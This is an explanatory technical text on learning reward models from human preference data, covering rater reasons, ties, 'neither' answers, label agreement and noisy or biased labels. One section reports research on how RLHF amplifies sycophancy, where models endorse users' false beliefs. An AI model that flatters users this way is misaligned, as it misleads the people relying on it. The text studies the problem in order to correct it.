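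Finally, they recruited 36 people for the mushroom task and assigned 12 to each type of question. The full method again learned best. People who answered all three questions didn't report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms. People who answered only the first two did report more frustration and took longer, although they had less to do than those who answered all three. With 12 people per group, these differences may be due to chance.

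A more serious limitation is that the participants weren't expressing their own preferences. The researchers gave them a reward function and trained them to calculate scores from it, so they knew exactly which features mattered. A rater comparing two essays may not know which features matter. Features are also harder to swap in text. Peng and colleagues give the example of toxicity, which can't simply be moved from one response to the other.

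In an earlier experiment, reported in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), Sumers, Ho and colleagues also found that unmentioned features can be informative, but interpreted them differently. In their game, a learner had eight seconds to collect coloured shapes. Only the teacher could see what the shapes were worth, and typed feedback after each round. The researchers first had 104 pairs of people play, then paired new teachers with artificial learners.

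The literal learner used only the features and the praise or criticism in each message. The pragmatic learner also took a neutral mention such as "pink circles" as praise, and it lowered its estimates for every feature the teacher hadn't mentioned. Over ten rounds, the literal learner averaged 34.7% of the highest possible score, the pragmatic learner 42.8% and human learners 44.3%. The human learners also saw their scores, which gave them extra information about what the shapes were worth.

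The researchers added both rules together, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the rule about unmentioned features. That rule also goes further than the one for mushrooms, because it treats an unmentioned feature as less valuable, not just irrelevant. That makes sense in a game where the teacher has to point out what is worth collecting. It would make less sense for a rater explaining a choice, who may leave out length because it wasn't the deciding factor.

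### What the rater controls

A pragmatic reading applies only to things that the rater could have done differently. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

P(reason | pair, choice) is proportional to P(reason) · P(pair | reason) · P(choice | pair, reason)

In an ordinary pipeline, software samples the two responses without knowing what the rater cares about, so P(pair | reason) is the same for every reason and cancels. The rater didn't pick the rejected response as a contrast, so its presence isn't evidence of what they meant to communicate. Their choice between the two is still evidence of their reason, as with brevity and caution in the painkiller example.

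Suppose an observer thinks a rater is equally likely to reward length or informativeness, and the rater chooses a padded answer over the original. If software supplied the pair, the observer's belief that the rater rewards length should rise to 64%, as in that example. Now suppose the rater created the pair to show what they care about. People who reward length would use a pair like this 90% of the time, and people who reward informativeness only 10% of the time. The observer's belief should then rise to 94%, even though the pair and the choice are the same.

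Raters control which response they choose, any grade they give and anything they write. Even a choice with no grade or comment can be an attempt to teach the language model. A rater who is tired of emojis may reject the better answer because it contains one, hoping the model will stop using them. The researchers who trained the backflipping robot had an obvious motive to teach, but contractors working through a queue of prompts may have less.

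Comments leave the most room for pragmatic inference, but silence about a feature is informative only if the rater knows what decided the choice and mentions all of it. Suppose raters give length and informativeness a weight of 1 each, but mention only informativeness because it sounds like the better reason. When one response leads by 1 on both, 88% of raters choose it. If developers conclude that length didn't matter and add a copy of every choice with the lengths swapped, the best fit is a weight of 2 on informativeness and 0 on length. The reward model then predicts that 88% of raters would choose a short, informative answer over a long, uninformative one, when they would actually split evenly. Developers could detect this error by showing raters some of the swapped pairs.

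### The cost of assuming that people teach

The grass example also shows what happens when the robot is wrong about the person. The table gives the average squared error of the robot's belief that grass is allowed, when grass is allowed half the time.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Pedagogic person | 0.06 | 0 |

Milli and Dragan prove that these four combinations come in the same order, apart from possible ties, in any task where the person and the robot share a goal. The proof has three steps. With a pedagogic person, the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because it makes the best use of what such a person does. A literal robot learns at least as much from a pedagogic person as from a literal one, because teaching is defined as an improvement for that robot. With a literal person, the literal robot does at least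 as well as the pragmatic one, because it correctly assumes that the person isn't teaching. So wrongly assuming that a person is teaching is worse than failing to recognize that they are.

This guarantees that the literal robot does better in the worst case, but not on average. In the grass example, the pragmatic robot has the lower average error if more than 60% of people are pedagogic. Whether to assume that people are teaching therefore depends partly on how many of them are.

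To test this on real behaviour, Milli and Dragan used an existing experiment in which 60 people moved through grids of coloured tiles. Each of the three colours could be safe or deduct points, so there were eight possible reward functions. In one condition, people were asked only to earn points. In the other, they also earned a bonus that depended on how well someone else did after watching them. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. Even with these teachers, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

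One reason is that many of these people didn't teach as the robot assumed. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In simulations, this mixture lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90%, but it still beat the literal robot, so people must have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways too. These people gave demonstrations rather than comparing text, but the result is a reason to start with a literal reading unless there is good evidence that raters are teaching.

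A model that predicts people better doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because it can be worse at inferring their reasons. Milli and Dragan prove this with an abstract example, which also works with raters' comments. Suppose three raters care about accuracy and six care about tone:

| What the rater cares about | "Correct" | "Better" | "Friendly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 raters | 1 rater | – |
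| Tone | – | 2 raters | 4 raters |

One model has these proportions exactly right. Another wrongly predicts that raters who care about tone write "better" two-thirds of the time and "friendly" one-third. Both models start with equal probabilities for the two reasons. When a rater writes "better", the first model gives a 50% chance that they care about tone, and the second gives 67%, which is the true share. The second model does better only because its error cancels out the false starting probabilities. With the correct ones, the first model would also give 67%. Developers therefore need to check the inferred reasons as well as how accurately a model predicts what raters do.

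### Putting inferred reasons into words

A language model can suggest the reason for a choice without anyone asking the rater. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to guess which features, such as clarity, conciseness or vividness of style, led to each choice in a dataset, though no rater confirmed the guesses. It then used them to write instructions for the language model in training, so that the mix of preferences the model served would stay similar. Without this step, the mix drifted further from the original in each round, as the model produced more of whatever the previous round had favoured.

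A guess about why someone chose a response can easily be wrong even when it comes with the right choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that write a critique of both responses before choosing one, and compares these critiques with ones that people wrote for the same pairs. In one example, the reward model and the person chose the same answer about the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model wrote that both answers were accurate and this one was better structured, while the person wrote that the other answer contained historical errors.

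Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques for 26% of its correct choices, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%, and a smaller specialised model for 44%. The first two models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. On mathematics problems, flawed reasoning behind a correct answer was very rare. A wrong argument seldom leads to the right number, but a guess between two responses is right half the time.

To correct this, Wang and colleagues gave reward models extra reward during training when they made the right choice and their critique matched the main points of the human one. These models chose more accurately than models rewarded for the choice alone. The method requires human-written critiques, which few preference datasets include, so they also trained another model to predict whether a critique would match a human one. The method also treats the human critique as the correct reason, although two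 people could prefer the same response for different good reasons.

Wojtowicz and colleagues instead let people correct the reasons inferred for their choices. A language model first lists reasons for choosing either option in many sample pairs, then condenses them into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour for films. Each option is represented by 4,096 numbers, and the method finds a direction in this space for each dimension. It then fits the Bradley–Terry model using only these ten directions. After each choice, it can show the person a plain-language description of what it has inferred, such as that they love highly emotional films.

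In two experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449, each person made 20 choices. Some people saw no inferred reasons, while others saw three after every choice. For each reason, they could confirm it, remove it or change its strength on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The table shows by how many percentage points each addition improved the model's predictions of choices it hadn't been fitted to.

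| Addition | Compared with | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions | Ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Confirming or removing reasons | Named dimensions alone | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Changing the strength of reasons | Named dimensions alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All of these gains were statistically significant, and the small loss was not. But random directions are an easy baseline. The ten directions along which the options varied most gave predictions about as good as the named dimensions did for films, and somewhat worse for dilemmas. For films, the main benefit of the names was therefore that people could read and correct them. The feedback helped most after only a few choices, when the choices themselves provided little information.

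Chatbot responses may be harder to describe with named dimensions. Fifteen dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between responses, while ten or fifteen captured 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. The researchers didn't test whether people's corrections helped for chatbot responses.

In both experiments, people also liked the corrected summaries of their preferences better than the uncorrected ones. Even the people who confirmed or removed reasons for choosing films did so, though their feedback hadn't improved the predictions at all. So a person's agreement with an inferred reason is weak evidence that it drove their choices. People also sometimes invent justifications, and may accept one just because it was suggested to them on the screen.

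## Ties, strength of preference and pairs where both responses are bad

Suppose four raters compare the same two answers to a medical question and all mark A as better. The dataset records four identical entries, even though the raters judged the answers differently. One thinks A is far better. Another finds the answers equally good and picks A because the form requires a choice. A third likes A's honesty and B's kindness and can't decide which matters more. The fourth wouldn't give either answer to a patient.

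Developers can avoid some of this loss by giving annotators more options, such as "tie", "neither" or a grade for how much better one response is. They then need a choice model that assigns a probability to each option.

### A choice model with ties

In 1967, the statisticians Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that people can't perceive very small differences. The rater perceives the reward gap plus some random noise. If the perceived difference is above a threshold α, they choose A. If it is below −α, they choose B. Anything in between is a tie. With logistic noise,

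P(A chosen) = σ(gap − α)

P(B chosen) = σ(−gap − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A chosen) − P(B chosen)

With α = 0, ties never happen and the formula is the Bradley–Terry model again. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set α to log 3, or about 1.1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. This gives the following probabilities:

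| Reward gap | A chosen | Tie | B chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 24.6% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 87.0% | 11.4% | 1.6% |

The loss on a tie is −log P(tie), which is lowest when the two rewards are equal, so each tie in the data pulls them together.

The statistician Roger Davidson proposed a different extension in 1970 to keep Luce's axiom, so that offering a tie doesn't change the odds of choosing A over B. In his model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B. At a gap of 1, the odds between A and B are 2.7 to 1, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Under Rao and Kupper's model they are 4.4 to 1, because the threshold removes a larger share of the votes for B.

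### What happens to ties without a tie button

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, argue that forcing a choice makes preferences look weaker than they are. They assume that raters follow Rao and Kupper's model, and that raters who would have declared a tie pick a response at random. At a gap of 1, A then gets its own 47.5% plus half of the ties, or 68% in total. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices finds a gap of 0.77. In general, with θ = exp(α),

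fitted gap = gap + log{[2θ + (1 + θ²)·exp(−gap)] / [1 + θ² + 2θ·exp(−gap)]}

The added term always has the opposite sign to the gap, and its size is at most log[(1 + θ²)/2θ], which is 0.51 when θ is 3.

Small gaps shrink proportionally more than large ones, so developers can't fully correct for the shrinkage by adjusting the drift penalty. They could if every gap shrank by the same proportion, because only the units would change. With θ at 3, the distortion is mild: a gap of 1 shrinks by 23% and a gap of 3 by 15%, so the larger gap looks 3.3 times as big as the smaller one instead of 3 times. With θ at 10, equally good responses tie 82% of the time, and the larger gap looks 4.4 times as big.

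Developers often drop close pairs instead. Chen and colleagues note that Meta discarded pairs with similar responses before training its Llama 3 language model with DPO. Whether this distorts the remaining preferences depends on which tie model is right. The table shows the fitted gap when the true gap is 1 and equally good responses tie half the time.

| What developers do with ties | If raters follow Rao and Kupper | If raters follow Davidson |
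|---|---|---|
| Fit the matching tie model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Drop ties and fit Bradley–Terry | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Force a choice, which raters make at random | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Under Davidson's model with this tie rate, random choices halve every gap exactly, so the damage is only a change of units.

The argument also depends heavily on raters choosing at random. In Rao and Kupper's account, a rater who declares a tie has still perceived a small difference. If raters follow that impression when forced to choose, they pick A whenever the perceived difference is above zero, which happens with probability σ(gap). The Bradley–Terry model then recovers the gap exactly, and forcing the choice does no harm. Developers could test which assumption is closer to the truth by letting raters declare ties and then asking them to choose anyway. If those choices tend to agree with other raters' choices, they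 aren't random.

Liu and colleagues didn't have human data of this kind. In a simulation where raters chose at random between tied responses, the tie model's estimates of the reward gap were closer to the true gap than the Bradley–Terry model's, but only by 0.02 to 0.04 on average. In another experiment, they used language models to label the ties.

Chen and colleagues found that adding close pairs to ordinary DPO training as normal wins made the model worse at both translation and summarization. It also kept the model closer to its starting point. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher one marked as chosen. For summaries, they used an existing set of comparisons and treated the pair with the smallest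 implied reward gap for each prompt as tied. Replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with either tie model let them add the same tied pairs without this loss in performance.

They explain the pull towards the starting point by noting that when raters split evenly, the ideal DPO model keeps the starting odds between the two responses. But DPO raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β, so at β = 0.1 even a 55 to 45 split multiplies the starting odds by 7.4. A few arbitrary labels on a close pair can produce such a split.

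### Where ties are common

Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, lets visitors declare a tie. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that ties there are concentrated among pairs of language models that win about equally often against each other. Both tie models predict this pattern if evenly matched language models tend to produce responses of similar quality. If each language model instead won clearly on half of the prompts, the two would still be evenly matched, but visitors would have little reason to declare ties.

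Lee looked at 34 model pairs with at least 200 votes each, not counting ties. The winner's share was 60% or less in only six of them. Identifying the better model in such close contests takes many votes. If the better model wins a share 0.5 + δ of the votes that aren't ties, a standard test at the 5% level needs about 2.63/δ² such votes to detect the difference 90% of the time. For a share of 56%, that is about 730 votes. If a fifth of visitors declare ties, the site needs more than 900 visitors.

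The frequency of ties also depends on the judge. Liu and colleagues used two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, to identify pairs of equally good responses in a public dataset. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labeled 847 as equally good and Qwen2 labeled 3,553. If human raters differ as much, a single threshold for all of them is wrong. Under Rao and Kupper's model, a rater with θ at 2 declares a tie on a third of equally good pairs, and one with θ at 10 does so on 82%, so a tie from the first rater is much stronger evidence that the responses are close.

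### Indifference and conflict

Raters may also declare a tie for very different reasons. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish between indifference, where nothing a person cares about gives them much reason to favour either option, and conflict, where their priorities pull strongly in opposite directions. In their examples, someone deciding whether a runaway trolley hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag is probably indifferent, while someone deciding whether it hits their mother or 1,000 strangers may be in conflict.

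In their model, a person has several priorities with different weights. Let s⁺ be the total weighted evidence for A and s⁻ the total for B. The person is

- indifferent if s⁺ + s⁻ is below a threshold t
- in conflict if s⁺ + s⁻ is at least t, but the difference between s⁺ and s⁻ is less than a fraction c of their sum
- decided otherwise.

In this example, t and c are both 0.25. One pair contains two similar recipes. The other contains a blunt answer (A) and a kind answer (B) to someone whose novel isn't very good. The last column uses the logistic formula with a consistency of 10, as in Flanigan and Si's simulations.

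| Pair | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | State | Bradley–Terry chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 0.10 | 0.05 | Indifferent | 62% |
| Recipes, with A improved | 0.25 | 0.05 | Prefers A | 88% |
| Blunt and kind | 0.40 | 0.35 | In conflict | 62% |
| Blunt and kind, with A improved | 0.55 | 0.35 | In conflict | 88% |

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between s⁺ and s⁻, so it treats the two original pairs as identical. But the same improvement settles the choice between the recipes and leaves the other rater as torn as before. Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley–Terry model, like any model that gives each option a single score, is a special case of their model. In that special case, both thresholds are zero and, on every priority, each case can be judged separately from the others.

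People do seem to experience this kind of difficulty. Flanigan and Si reviewed 20 interviews in which people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. They found signs of indecision in 18 of the interviews, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard. One participant said they wouldn't sleep well after making the decision.

To measure the harm from forcing people to answer, Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people choosing between recipients with five features. The learning algorithm assumed everyone followed the Bradley–Terry model, but the simulated people used a different rule when undecided. The table shows how much worse the learned rule's decisions were, as a share of the difference between the best and worst options.

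| What undecided people do | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their most important priority that clearly favours one option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the recipient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Forced answers did little harm to typical decisions but a lot of harm to rare ones. The learned weights were also off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, which matters if anyone treats them as a description of what the person values.

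Letting people say they were undecided helped the algorithm learn faster. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, out of a maximum of 2. It was 0.16 when people answered every question exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and 0.34 when the algorithm threw away the undecided answers. An undecided answer helps because it shows that the evidence on both sides is nearly balanced or weak, which rules out many possible weights. A single "can't decide" button worked almost as well as separate buttons for indifference and conflict.

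These results probably overstate the benefit for human raters. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from some noise, and the algorithm selected the questions predicted to be most informative. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse the button to avoid the effort of deciding. Even in the simulations, forced choices did better when people were undecided about almost everything, provided their answers still followed the Bradley–Terry model.

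Flanigan and Si also study wishes that no single comparison can reveal. Suppose someone has two equal prizes to give to Ana and Ben, and mainly wants each of them to get one. If we ask only who should get the first prize, this wish gives the person no reason to pick either, because the right answer depends on who gets the second. If they also slightly favour Ana because she is a relative, they will tend to choose her for both prizes when asked about each prize separately. An algorithm trained on these answers will learn to give Ana both, which is almost the opposite of what the person wants. Flanigan and Si prove that in cases like this, no number of questions about single prizes can show how much the person cares about sharing. Raters of chatbot responses could have similar wishes, for instance that a model's jokes about politicians don't all target the same party.

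### "Neither" as a zero point

An outside option gives raters a way to reject every response shown. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, treat it as one more option in the choice set, with a reward equal to the rater's standard for that prompt. Comparisons leave the level of the reward open for every prompt, so developers can set the outside option's reward to zero and measure the responses from there:

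P(A chosen) = exp(r(A)) / [1 + exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

P(neither) = 1 / [1 + exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing one by the other shows that r(A) is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over "neither". A positive reward means more than half of raters would accept A if it were the only response offered.

Suppose 100 raters judge a pair of responses to each of two prompts:

| | A | B | Neither | r(A) | r(B) |
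|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 60 | 30 | 10 | 1.79 | 1.10 |
| Hard prompt | 20 | 10 | 70 | −1.25 | −1.95 |

A gets twice as many votes as B on both the easy and the hard prompt, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the same reward gap, 0.69, for each. Adding the outside option shows that both responses are acceptable on the easy prompt and unacceptable on the hard one. The standard for an acceptable response can differ between prompts. Rho and Lee expect raters to be stricter about a factual question than about a creative one, so a reward of 1 doesn't mean the same absolute quality on every prompt.

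Developers also have to keep the "neither" answers in their natural proportion. Suppose raters choose "neither" 70% of the time and each response 15% of the time. If developers resample the data to make all three answers equally common, every reward rises by log(0.70/0.15), or 1.54, and many unacceptable responses appear acceptable.

Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews. They trained a small language model to write positive reviews, gave it the openings of negative ones, and had it write two continuations for each. A sentiment classifier scored every continuation from −1 to 1, with zero as the standard for acceptability. Rho and Lee added random noise to the scores and recorded the highest of the three options (the two continuations and the zero standard) as the choice, so no human rater took part. They fitted a reward model to 10,000 of these choices.

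The experiment used the reward model for best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N raises the average quality, but it also gives the reward model more chances to overrate a bad response. If all 32 responses to a prompt are bad and each has a 2% chance of getting a positive score, there is a 48% chance that at least one of them gets one. In the experiment, the reward model accepted 104 unacceptable reviews when N was 1 and 210 when N was 32.

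To reduce this, Rho and Lee generated the reviews in two batches of 16 and required a higher score as the number of attempts grew. They set these thresholds using prompts for which the language model rarely wrote anything acceptable. They also tried a faster version that stopped after the first batch if any review scored above zero.

| | All 32 at once | Two batches, higher thresholds | Two batches, threshold of zero |
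|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable reviews accepted | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Acceptable reviews rejected | 74 | 548 | 73 |
| Share of acceptable reviews accepted | 95.4% | 65.7% | 95.4% |

The higher thresholds cut the number of accepted bad reviews by 70%, but the system also rejected 474 more good ones. That trade could be sensible for a medical chatbot that can pass difficult questions to a person, but poor for a tool that suggests film reviews. The faster version took 23% less time.

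The zero point worked less well than the headline result suggests, because the improvement came from raising the threshold above zero. With the threshold at zero, the reward model accepted 54% of the unacceptable reviews that it had picked as the best of 32. Rho and Lee also didn't compare their model with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with a threshold chosen using a few hundred accept-or-reject labels, which might have done as well.

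The formula also has the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose half of all raters would accept a response, so its reward should be zero. If the other response is a close paraphrase, the same half accept both and split their votes between them. Each response gets 25% of the votes and "neither" gets 50%, so the fitted reward of each response is −0.69. Two acceptable responses then look unacceptable only because they are alike. Rho and Lee call the underlying assumption tolerable for their setting, but responses sampled from the same language model are often alike.

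### Grades, reasons and the meaning of an extra answer

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference datasets combine several of these answers. Raters mark how strongly they prefer a response, justify their choice in writing, and can say that neither response is valid. According to Rho and Lee, NVIDIA used the "neither" answers in HelpSteer2-Preference only to decide which pairs to remove before training. If the formula above is right, removing these pairs doesn't bias the reward gaps, because the odds between A and B are the same with or without the outside option. But it discards the only evidence about which responses are good enough.

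Developers can use a grade in at least two ways. They can subtract a margin m, which grows with the grade, from the gap between the two responses' scores, so that the loss becomes −log σ(gap − m). If the chosen response is ahead by 2, the loss is 0.13 without a margin and 0.31 with a margin of 1, so training with the margin pushes the scores further apart. They can also multiply the loss by the grade, so that strong preferences count for more.

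Weighting votes by strength of preference can reverse a majority. Suppose 73 raters find A slightly better (grade 1) and 27 find B much better (grade 3). The weighted votes are 73 for A and 81 for B, so the fitted reward is higher for B. This may be what developers want if B's supporters care three times as much, but some people use the ends of a scale more readily than others. Raters may also choose "much better" to express certainty rather than importance, for example when comparing an answer with a misspelled copy of it.

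A rater may choose "neither" because both responses are false, because both are unsafe, or because the rater doesn't know enough to judge. Only the first two are reasons to lower the rewards. A "tie" doesn't show whether both responses are excellent or both are useless, so developers would learn more from a form that offers "both good", "both bad" and "can't judge" separately. But raters would take longer to learn that form, and they would have more ways to avoid a difficult comparison.

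## Errors and inattention in the labels

Label noise means choices that differ from those the same rater would make after careful consideration. Raters misread, click the wrong button, get tired, or are misled by an answer they had no time to check. The harm depends on how many errors there are and which pairs they affect. Random flips affect every pair at the same rate. Other errors become more common as the reward gap shrinks, because nearly equal responses are easy to confuse. Errors can also consistently favour one kind of response, for example when raters who skim choose the longer answer or the one that agrees with the user.

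### How often raters agree

Careful judgements are rarely recorded, so researchers usually measure how often raters agree. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time in 2022. Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 160,000 pairs, the same year. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between researchers and raters for this dataset. Wu also had 50 people recruited online compare responses from it, and they matched its labels only 56% of the time.

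In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people judging which argument was more persuasive agreed equally rarely. People also disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them.

| Who agrees with whom | Year | Agreement | Accuracy of each, if errors are independent |
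|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's raters with one another | 2022 | 73% | 84% |
| Researchers with HH-RLHF's raters | 2022 | 63% | 75% |
| Wu's participants with HH-RLHF's labels | 2026 | 56% | 67% |
| Raters of persuasive arguments with one another | 2026 | 56% | 67% |
| Raters with themselves after three days | 2026 | 68% | 80% |

The last column assumes that every pair has a right answer, which each party independently picks with probability a. The two parties then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)².

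Agreement can be much higher or lower than accuracy. Suppose an answer contains a convincing falsehood and 90% of raters choose it. Two raters then agree 82% of the time, although only 10% of raters are right. A rater who makes the same mistake again three days later looks reliable. Low agreement may only mean that the two responses are about equally good or that the raters want different things, neither of which is an error.

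Agreement also depends on how easily people agree by chance. For *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. But an annotator who accepts everything would agree that often with anyone who accepts 199. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

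When raters choose between two responses shown in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46, and 56% gives 0.12.

Estimates of the error rate in a single dataset vary widely. Wu infers from the 63% figure that 10% to 15% of HH-RLHF's labels are noise. That seems low, since the figure implies 25% if researchers and raters err equally often, and 37% if the researchers are always right. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all of the labels, and the model contradicted 25% of them. Reversing those labels improved DPO's results, so more of them were probably wrong than right.

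### Random flips

Suppose a share ε of labels, picked at random, are the wrong way round. A response that would otherwise win with probability P now wins with probability

P′ = (1 − ε)·P + ε·(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·P

If 20% of labels are flipped, a response that people actually prefer 88% of the time wins only 73% of the recorded comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those labels gives a reward gap of about 1 between the two responses instead of 2.

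| True gap | Fitted gap, 10% flipped | Fitted gap, 20% flipped | Fitted gap, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.40 |

As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the order of the responses stays the same, because P′ is above 50% whenever P is. But wide gaps shrink more than narrow ones, and with 20% flips no gap can exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Because the shrinkage is uneven, developers can't undo it by adjusting the drift penalty. The gaps between three responses also no longer add up. Two neighboring gaps of 1 become 0.57 each, or 1.14 together, while the gap of 2 between the outer responses becomes 0.99, so the fitted rewards can't match all three exactly.

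Flips also increase the number of labels needed, by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)² for nearly even choices. This factor is 2.8 when 20% of labels are flipped. Lee's formula gave about 730 votes to detect a model that wins 56% of the time. With a fifth of the votes flipped, that model wins 53.6% of the recorded votes, and detecting it takes about 2,000 votes.

### Errors on close pairs

In the Bradley–Terry model, raters are already more likely to make mistakes when two responses are close in quality, and there is evidence that this happens. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had called one response "slightly better" preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%). For the other comparisons, the figure works out to 74%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) similarly reports more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

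If these errors follow the logistic curve, a dataset can contain many of them and still be useful. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater. It labelled 300,000 pairs twice, once by always choosing the response it scored higher and once by choosing at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The two sets differed on 33.6% of pairs. They then trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 labels and used them for best-of-N sampling. With M labels, the best achievable improvement grew roughly in proportion to √log M for both sets, though the fit was slightly less close for the noisy labels.

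No human raters took part in this experiment. A third of the labels were "wrong", but they were wrong in exactly the way the fitted model assumes. The result also concerns the shape of the growth, so it doesn't show that noisy labels produce equally good responses.

### Errors that lean one way

Suppose raters overrate the longer of two answers by 1 on the reward scale. If the longer answer is really worse by 0.5, they still choose it 62% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices perfectly with a reward that includes a bonus for length. Collecting more data only makes the estimate of that bonus more precise. The choices can't show that the bonus is a mistake, because raters who truly valued length would make the same ones.

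Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this problem for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it's false. They assume unlimited data, so that random errors average out. Under that assumption, only mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, can make the reward favour agreement. They average the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response over the mixed pairs that the starting language model would produce. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing responses get the higher average reward exactly when this average is positive.

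Counting wins isn't enough, because one kind of response can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. Suppose there is one agreeing response and ten equally common correcting ones. The agreeing response beats nine of them 58% of the time, but beats the tenth, an excellent correction, only 2% of the time. It wins 52% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.10, so the correcting responses have the higher average reward.

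Training can turn a mild lean in the labels into a strong one in the model. Suppose that whenever one response endorses a user's false belief and the other doesn't, 60% of raters choose the one that endorses it. This gives a reward gap of 0.41. If the starting language model endorses the belief 40% of the time, the trained model endorses it 50% of the time with a drift penalty β of 1, and 97% of the time with β at 0.1. Randomly flipped labels would weaken the lean but never cancel it. If the starting model almost never endorses the belief, even a biased reward has little to amplify.

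Shapira and colleagues also measured how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsing responses had the higher average score. Best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on these questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

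The experiment doesn't establish that biased raters caused the lean, because a reward model may also favour a false answer when it lacks the knowledge to identify the true one. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the problem is worse when people rate responses to their own prompts, since they may share the misconception in their question. Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would bring the rate back to 40%, but developers would need a reliable way to detect such responses.

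### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu tested how much random corruption reward models can tolerate by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of HH-RLHF's training pairs. One reward model, based on DeBERTa-v3, had 86 million parameters, and the other, based on Gemma 2, had 2 billion. Wu trained each several times and tested it on 8,552 pairs whose labels were left alone. These are the results for the smaller model:

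| Training labels flipped | Drop in accuracy, in percentage points | Test pairs on which the model's preference changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 20% | 2.5 | – |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

The reward margin, the average score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, fell much faster than accuracy. According to curves Wu fitted to the results, flipping 16% of labels halved the margin for the smaller model, and flipping 33% halved it for the larger one.

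Random flips would largely explain the nearly constant accuracy that Wu presents as a failure of the standard test, because they shrink the gaps between scores without changing the order. A gap of 3 should shrink by half when 15% of labels are flipped, and a very small gap when 25% are. The larger model's 33% is outside this range, so something else about its training or the fitted curve must also have played a part.

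Accuracy didn't show all of the damage, however. With 30% flips, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, but its preference changed on 20% of test pairs. So about 12% of its preferences must have gone from right to wrong, and 8% from wrong to right. The correlation between its scores and response length also rose from 0.16 to 0.29. At 50% flips, where the labels contain no information, the model still tended to rank longer responses higher.

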